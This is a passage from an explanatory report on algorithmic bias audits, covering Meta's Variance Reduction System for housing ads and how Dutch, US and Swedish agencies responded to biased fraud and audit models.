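A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. Meta calculates variance separately for sex and race. Users report their sex in their profiles, and Meta estimates their race with BISG from their surnames and zip codes. The racial groups are Black, Hispanic, white and other.

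To reduce the variance, the system changes the ad's bids. Each time a user is about to see an ad, Meta holds an auction among the ads that target that user, and scores each one:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a housing ad bids 10, the user has a 2% chance of clicking, and the quality score is 0.05. The ad's total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so it loses to a shoe ad that scores 0.28. If the housing ad has been reaching too few people like this user, the system might multiply its bid by 1.2. This raises the total value to 12 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.29, and the housing ad wins. The system can also lower bids for users whose group has seen the ad too often.

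The part of the system that raises or lowers bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance figures, but not the user's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to narrow the gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if this works, the effect is the same as using sex and race directly. The indirect design may still be easier to defend in court than an explicit rule for each race.

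The baseline is less neutral than it looks because it gives more weight to heavy users of Meta's platforms. Suppose an eligible audience contains 100 men who each saw 100 ads last month and 100 women who each saw 300. The men's eligible share is 25%, so an ad that gives them 25% of its impressions has no variance. The baseline also depends on the advertiser's targeting. If a landlord targets a mostly white area, the system is designed to match that area's racial mix.

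### What the targets required

The settlement doesn't require every ad to have a low variance. It sets a minimum for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. U.S. Department of Justice (2023), a letter to the court, lists targets that rose in three stages during 2023. These are the first and last stages for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, with the results that Meta reported:

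| Limit on variance | Target for April 2023 | Result | Target for December 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Slightly lower targets apply to all housing ads with at least 300 impressions, and Meta met those too.

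A limit of 10% allows quite large disparities. In the example with men and women, the variance is exactly 10%, and men see the ad only two-thirds as often as women. By the four-fifths rule for hiring, that would call for scrutiny. The limit is looser still for small groups. If Black users have an eligible share of 10% and the ad goes to none of them, the variance is

½ × (|0.1 − 0| + |0.9 − 1|) = 0.1

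An ad that no Black user ever saw could therefore count as a success under the 10% limit, though not under the 5% one.

### What the reviewer could check

The reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, was somewhere between a commissioned auditor and an independent one. Meta proposed and paid the firm, but the government had to approve the choice. If Meta had refused to hand over information that Guidehouse considered necessary, the court could have settled the dispute.

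For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta gave Guidehouse the totals for each group and its own variance calculation. Guidehouse repeated the calculation, and its coverage figures matched Meta's to the decimal place. The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were right, because Guidehouse had no records of individual users and ran no ads of its own. It also received no information about what the ads cost.

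Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) tested parts of Meta's process on invented users and ads. Meta adds random noise to its racial counts, which it says prevents anyone from identifying a person's estimated race. In the tests, the noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of ads within the 10% limit from 96.0% to 85.3%. If the noise affects real ads the same way, the true share of Meta's ads within the limit is higher than it reports. But the noise makes measurements of single ads unreliable. For one invented ad, 30 runs on the same data gave variances from 2.9% to 26.3%. Imana and colleagues warn that Meta could attribute a discrepancy found by outsiders to the noise.

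Another problem appeared in late 2023, the first period in which the final targets applied. Meta estimates each eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users, but a software fault made many samples too small. In data from the last five weeks of the year, about 27% fell short of the number requested. Guidehouse calculated in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that the fault could not have changed the result, although Meta had passed one of the racial targets by only 1.2 points. Guidehouse treated 385 users as an adequate sample because it gives a margin of error of five percentage points. That margin is as wide as the stricter limit on variance, but fewer than 0.3% of samples had fewer than 385 users.

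Guidehouse confirmed in all five of its published reviews, the last covering May to August 2024, that Meta had met its targets. But the reviews compared Meta's results only with those targets, not with how ads would have been delivered without the change. If most housing ads already had a low variance by sex, Meta could have met much of its target for sex without changing anything.

### An independent test with the system on and off

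Imana and colleagues made the missing comparison by running the same ad with and without the system. They needed only an ordinary advertiser's account, because Meta applies the system to any ad the advertiser labels as housing. Meta's rules require that label on real housing ads, so the researchers couldn't run those without the system. They instead used other ads and labelled one copy of each as housing. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

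Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The researchers tested all six ads for both sex and race, on three audiences each, which made 36 pairs.

Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, but it reports where those people are. The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race, and took Black voters from one set of media markets and white voters from another. They could then infer the race of an ad's audience from its location. The test therefore didn't rely on Meta's estimates of race, which can contain errors that hide a disparity.

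Without the system, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was less variance by sex to correct, since even without the system it was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that had the system on. This makes the system look somewhat better than it should, because those ads are bound to be fairly close to their own average. But a second estimate, based on how many people from each group Meta could match to real accounts, was almost the same (43% Black instead of 42%), so the fall in racial variance is probably real.

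On average, the system also cut the number of people an ad reached for the same budget by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how the system changed their bids or what that cost them.

The figures for reach and cost are less certain than those for variance. The researchers showed the two copies to different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, but competition from other advertisers may have differed between those audiences. The test also can't separate the system's effects from those of anything else Meta does to ads labelled as housing. The campaigns were small and advertised products other than housing, so a large property company might see a different increase in cost.

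### Job and credit ads

Imana and colleagues also tested Meta's voluntary extension of the system. They ran the hair-product ad, which Meta's software tends to show to Black women, under different labels:

| Label on the ad | Share of the audience that was Black | Variance from the estimated baseline of 42% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | 18–23% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |

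With the employment and credit labels, the results were much closer to ordinary delivery than to those for housing. Meta had described the system as the same in all three areas, but it had to meet targets and submit to a review only for housing.

The test used only one ad, repeated on three audiences for each label, and it wasn't a real job or credit ad. Still, it is unusually direct evidence about legal pressure, because the company and the technology were the same under each label. Meta could reduce the disparity further for employment and credit, since it did so for the same ad under the housing label.

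### Gaps in the settlement's terms

Meta could meet the targets without doing much to help people looking for a home. The settlement measures variance by impressions instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

The terms also allow levelling down, because Meta could eliminate a variance by showing an ad to fewer men without showing it to more women. The researchers saw this in four of the six pairs that used the hair-product ad, where both groups saw less of the ad with the system on. The settlement could have prevented this by requiring that the total number of people reached not fall.

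Finally, every ad above the minimum number of impressions counts equally. For race, 19% of ads may exceed the 10% limit, and Meta could let those be the ads with the most impressions. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total. Leaving out the largest 19% of ads would exempt 79% of the impressions, compared with 19% if the ads were chosen at random.

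That calculation shows only what the terms permit, and housing ads may vary less in size than political ones. Guidehouse's figures give a slight reason to doubt that Meta favoured small ads. In late 2023, coverage was 1.0 to 4.6 points higher, depending on the limit, for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all those with at least 300. These figures don't show how ads with a million impressions fared. Guidehouse received the number of impressions for every ad, so it could have checked the largest ones. The researchers recommend that reviewers do this, and suggest separate targets for small and large ads.

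*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and regulators based on the same evaluation, adds that the system covers too few kinds of discrimination. The targets cover only sex and race, but housing law also protects people on grounds such as disability, religion and national origin. (*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reports that Meta later added age, which federal housing law doesn't cover.) The targets also don't cover combinations of sex and race. An ad shown only to equal numbers of Black men and white women could have no variance by sex or by race, although no Black woman saw it.

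### Would splitting the budget work better?

The loss of reach may be due to Meta's design rather than the goal of fairer delivery. Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons with Meta's system, the ad reached more people in every group they examined, at a lower cost per person.

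The budget-splitting results are good evidence that Meta could have found a cheaper method. The researchers compared budget-splitting with Meta's system, not with ordinary delivery, so fair delivery may still cost more than ordinary delivery. They also caution that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. They report results for reach and cost, so it isn't clear whether budget-splitting would meet the settlement's variance targets.

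Advertisers couldn't easily split their budgets by race themselves. The settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers options to target people by race or sex, and most advertisers don't know the race of their audience. Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates of race it already makes. But a separate budget for each race would be more openly based on race than the present system, which would make it more vulnerable to a legal challenge. The researchers don't present separate budgets as a final solution.

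Meta's software predicts which ads are relevant to a person from imperfect signals such as past clicks, and the Variance Reduction System corrects the results group by group. The researchers also consider what users want, and suggest letting people turn off this personalisation for housing, job and credit ads. Someone looking for a flat could then see ads for flats even if Meta's software predicts that people like them rarely click on such ads.

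### After court oversight

The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026. The reviews, the court's power to enforce the terms and Meta's duty to run the system would all end then, as would the government's promise not to sue Meta over the same practices.

Neither Meta nor the Justice Department seems to have said publicly whether the system is still running. The department's web page about the lawsuit, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, was last updated in January 2025 and lists five reviews. The settlement's timetable called for five more by the end of April 2026. Guidehouse may have completed them, but without published results, outsiders can't tell whether Meta kept meeting its targets after August 2024.

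Meta has some reasons to keep the system. The company has already built it, advertisers bear much of the cost, and private groups could sue again if the disparities returned. But the federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims since 2025, so it seems unlikely to seek an extension. Meta's weaker results for job and credit ads also suggest that it may do less without court supervision.

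Any researcher with an advertiser's account and a copy of North Carolina's voter records could check whether the change worked by repeating the 36 paired campaigns, without waiting for an announcement. The ads would cost $1,440.

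## What makes public agencies correct or withdraw biased systems?

Public agencies aren't under the commercial pressure that helped to improve face-analysis software, because a student can't get a state grant from a rival agency and nobody chooses their own tax authority. Agencies have legal duties and overseers instead. Sweden's constitution requires public bodies to treat people equally, and US law requires the tax agency to evaluate every employee partly on whether they treat taxpayers fairly. Journalists can request an agency's records, courts can overturn its decisions, parliaments can question its minister, and data protection authorities can demand written answers.

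These duties seldom lead agencies to look for bias. Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a review by Sweden's national audit office, examined seven agencies and found that they mostly wait for complaints and rarely compare outcomes between ethnic groups. The agencies receive few complaints. For example, Swedish customs made almost 100,000 physical checks in 2024 and received 12 complaints of discrimination based on ethnicity or age.

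### Student grants in the Netherlands

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays students who live away from their parents about €200 more a month. In 2012 it began using an algorithm to help choose which students' addresses to inspect. By 2023 inspectors had visited almost 27,000 students, and DUO had accused almost 10,000 of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*.

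The algorithm didn't use data on migration background, but it gave higher risk scores to vocational students and to students who lived close to their parents. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* reports that students with a migration background tend to live closer to home.

Journalists exposed the pattern by asking 32 lawyers about 376 students they had represented. Of those cases, 97% involved students from ethnic minorities. A court hearing one student's case would not have seen this. As a measurement it was weak, since students who hire lawyers may not be typical and the journalists had to judge backgrounds largely from surnames. But it was enough to get a quick response. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the algorithm and commissioned an investigation from the consultancy PwC. The data protection authority opened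 its own inquiry in July 2023, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO to be investigated by Data Protection Authority* (2023). (DutchNews.nl dates the exposure to June 2024, which must be a mistake.)

PwC concluded that DUO had discriminated indirectly, and that its staff had made this worse by carrying out more checks in areas where many immigrants lived (DutchNews.nl, 2024). The government apologised about eight months after the story broke. Firm figures came only later, when the national statistics office supplied data on students' origins. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students of non-European descent received more visits than others even when their risk scores were low, which the algorithm's scores alone can't explain.

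DUO could have found the problem earlier. Two lawyers and a student had told the agency they suspected ethnic profiling, although it had claimed never to have received such a warning, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling*. After an earlier scandal over childcare benefits, parliament also ordered agencies to check whether they used indicators related to origin, such as birthplace or nationality. An official audit found fault with DUO's answer, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO must re-examine the processing of personal data*. Even a careful check for such indicators could have missed the distance to a parent's home.

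In 2026, about three years after the exposure, the government offered €500 each to about 12,000 students whom inspectors had visited and €2,000 each to 10,000 who had lost grant money or faced other sanctions. The larger sum is roughly the difference between the two grants over one year. Students who lost more can claim more if they have evidence. The government expects the scheme to cost €80 million. It isn't clear how DUO now chooses whom to visit.

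### Tax audits in the United States

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), doesn't record taxpayers' race, so a January 2023 study by university and Treasury Department researchers estimated it. The study found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, as Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* reports. The result is a range because the study relied on estimates of race.

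Most of the disparity arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but faced 43% of the audits of them, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*. Everyone else made 79% of the claims and faced 57% of the audits, so the ratio between the two audit rates was

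(43 / 21) ÷ (57 / 79) = 2.8

TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS, is the best account of what happened next. It includes the IRS's explanation for part of the disparity. To confirm that a child on a tax return qualifies, the IRS relies on records that link children to parents. Those records more often lacked the Social Security numbers of Black and Hispanic fathers, which made their claims harder to verify. The Stanford-led study had also found that auditing more complex returns, with more unpaid tax at stake, would both raise more revenue and reduce the disparity.

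The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023, four months after the study. The agency introduced a new scoring model for returns processed from 2024. The IRS also filled in many of the missing numbers, though more of the mothers' than the fathers'. It began work on two machine-learning models for choosing audits, and started 53% fewer EITC audits in fiscal year 2024 (86,521) than in 2023 (183,607).

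That cut in EITC audits spared many Black taxpayers an audit, and it may have narrowed the overall gap. But if the IRS still chose among EITC claimants as before, Black claimants would remain 2.8 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. The same division increased its other audits from 64,526 to 160,107, so the total hardly changed. The effect on the racial gap depends partly on who received those extra audits.

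Nobody has shown that the disparity in IRS audits shrank. In September 2024 a Treasury advisory subcommittee called the changes promising but could not tell from the available data whether they would work (U.S. Treasury, 2024). By May 2025 the IRS had done a preliminary analysis of the new scoring model but thought it too early to report findings before most of the audits had closed. TIGTA criticised the agency for having no target for reducing the disparity, and the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

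### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tested its model for bias before using it on anyone. The city wanted software to decide which welfare applications to investigate, a job staff did by hand. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a mistaken flag does harm even if the city later approves the application. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project and a separate analysis by journalists, whose tests the city ran on its own data.

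The city trained the model on past investigations, using 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which stated race or sex. The first version gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

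Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that mistaken investigations would burden both groups equally. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data were labelled as deserving investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. Those labels depended on caseworkers' judgment, which may have been biased.

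To correct the model, the city retrained it, weighting some past cases more heavily than others. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals. Among those who hadn't, it did the reverse. In tests before the retraining, non-Western nationals were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged. Afterward, the two groups were almost equal, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

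From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men to be. The model also flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, while the share of investigations that were justified barely changed.

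Part of this was probably due to a poorly set decision threshold. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so a threshold suited to the training data would flag too many applicants in real use. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance because the pilot lasted only three months.

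In late November 2023 the city ended the project. The city gave up little by doing so, because the model was no better than city staff at finding applications that deserved investigation. British police kept using their biased face-search software, which was giving them leads.

### Sweden's parental benefit

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, pays parents who stay home from work with a sick child. From 2013 it used machine learning to pick claims for investigation. In 2018 a government inspectorate concluded that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected the finding and questioned the inspectorate's method.

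Reporters at Lighthouse Reports asked the agency for information in October 2021, and it refused for three years. It even declared figures confidential that it had already published in its annual reports. The reporters eventually got the data from the inspectorate, as Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains. The data covered 6,129 people whose claims the agency had investigated in 2017, of whom the model had picked 5,082 and the agency had chosen 1,047 at random. The random cases made the audit possible because they show how often each group makes mistakes when no model has chosen whom to check.

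| Comparison | How many times as likely to be selected | How many times as likely to be wrongly flagged | How often a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | Less often for women |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | More often for foreign background |
| No degree and degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | More often without a degree |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | More often below the median |

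The third column compares people who had made no mistake. For three of the four groups, the agency could have offered the same defence as the developer of COMPAS, since flags were at least as reliable for the group flagged most often. It could not defend the model's treatment of women this way, because they made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, yet the model selected them more often and was wrong about them more often.

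The agency had also designed its own fairness test, although it is unclear whether the agency ever used it. A group fails the first step only if its share of the people selected is double or half its share of a random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. If women were half of the random sample, they could be almost 80% of the people selected, nearly four times as many as men, and the model would still pass. The second step, which checks how reliable the flags are, applies only to groups that fail the first. The journalists ran the 2017 data through both steps and found that the model would have needed no correction.

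The journalists published their findings in November 2024. The agency didn't dispute their analysis, but said that being wrongly flagged was not a disadvantage because a person always makes the final decision. On June 19, 2025, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, sent the agency questions about the system and cited the journalists' article as a reason (IMY's *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025)). The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. IMY then closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful, because the use it meant to examine had ended (IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025)).

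The agency gave a different reason for stopping. It told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU AI Act, which classes welfare systems as high-risk. It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now report when their staff are absent. These reports may matter more than the withdrawal, because an agency that can check whether a parent was at work has less need to guess from the parent's other characteristics.

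The agency still uses some risk profiles. Försäkringskassan's March 2026 report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, describes one used for sickness benefit that looks for people whose employers paid them for the same period. It also describes a pilot aimed at the small group that the agency holds responsible for most deliberate overpayments. The agency says it assesses the risk of discrimination before it starts using such an AI system, but the report gives no results by group.

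### What came before the change

| | DUO | IRS | Amsterdam | Försäkringskassan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the bias | Journalists | University and Treasury researchers | The city itself | An inspectorate, then journalists |
| Time from finding to change | Months | About a year | About three months after the pilot | Seven years |
| What the agency did | Stopped the algorithm; the government later paid compensation | Changed how it selects audits and made fewer of one kind | Ended the project | Stopped using the model for one benefit |
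| Published re-audit | None found | None by May 2025 | None | None found |

Access to good data doesn't explain which agency acted fastest. The Dutch minister stopped DUO's algorithm based on lawyers' case files, nearly a year before anyone had reliable figures. The Swedish agency kept its model for seven years after inspectors analysed a random sample. Good data did make a finding harder to dismiss. Treasury researchers had worked on the tax study, and the IRS later confirmed the disparity with its own research.

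Legal duties don't explain the timing either, since they were in force in Sweden and the United States long before anything changed. They seem to work when someone with power over an agency asks about a particular system. The Swedish agency kept its model after the inspectorate's finding and the press coverage, but dropped it within about two months of receiving IMY's questions. This suggests the inquiry mattered, although the AI Act and the new data from employers could have led to the same decision.

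Sweden's equality ombudsman has authority over the decisions of Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, and could have questioned it years earlier. But Riksrevisionen, the national audit office, found that the ombudsman lets individual complaints guide its supervision, and recommended that it also consider opening cases on its own initiative. The Swedish government replied in August 2026 that it had told the ombudsman to help agencies examine their own risks of discrimination.

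Press attention came before the changes at DUO and in Sweden. In Amsterdam, reporters had requested the model's documents in January 2023, before the pilot, so officials knew that outsiders were watching. But the city ended the project because of evidence from its own tests. Amsterdam is the clearest case of people inside an agency pushing for fairness, because its officials aimed to avoid bias from the start. The IRS commissioner publicly promised to fix the disparity, though TIGTA's criticism shows that his promise didn't include a target.

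Three of the four agencies dropped a system instead of repairing it. Because these are well-known cases, we can't tell from them how common each response is, but there are reasons to expect withdrawal. DUO, Amsterdam and Försäkringskassan could keep paying benefits without a model. Withdrawal also ended IMY's inquiry, which a repair might not have done. The IRS can hardly stop auditing, so it had to change how it chose whom to audit.

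### Are the people who take over less biased?

Withdrawing a model usually returns its decisions to staff, who may be no fairer. At DUO, staff had also contributed to the discrimination, and stopping the algorithm would not have corrected their choices. Riksrevisionen reports that caseworkers at Försäkringskassan tended to assume that people with foreign-sounding names didn't speak Swedish, and so wrote to them instead of phoning, which could delay their cases. It also cites a study of drug investigations in Sweden, which found that when the suspect's mother was born in Africa or south-west Asia, police closed about 30% of cases because no crime had occurred, compared with about 15% when she was born in a Nordic country. In an experiment on how the public employment service monitors job seekers, however, staff treated the groups alike.

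Only Amsterdam compared a model directly with the staff it would replace. Its caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch applicants apparently more often than non-Dutch ones. The first version of the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers, but in tests the corrected version looked fairer than the caseworkers. During the pilot the model replaced the caseworkers completely, so the city could not compare the two. Ending the project was reasonable given how badly the pilot went, but it brought back a process with a known bias against women.

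Agencies can also choose some cases at random, as Försäkringskassan did, which gives every claimant the same chance of a check but finds fewer mistakes than a good model would. They can check claims against reliable records, or investigate fewer people. Whichever they choose, they can test their staff for bias the same way they would test a model, by comparing how often each group is investigated without good reason. Barcelona's employment agency let outsiders examine its staff's work as well. If an agency replaces a biased model with staff and never tests them, the bias may continue without being measured.
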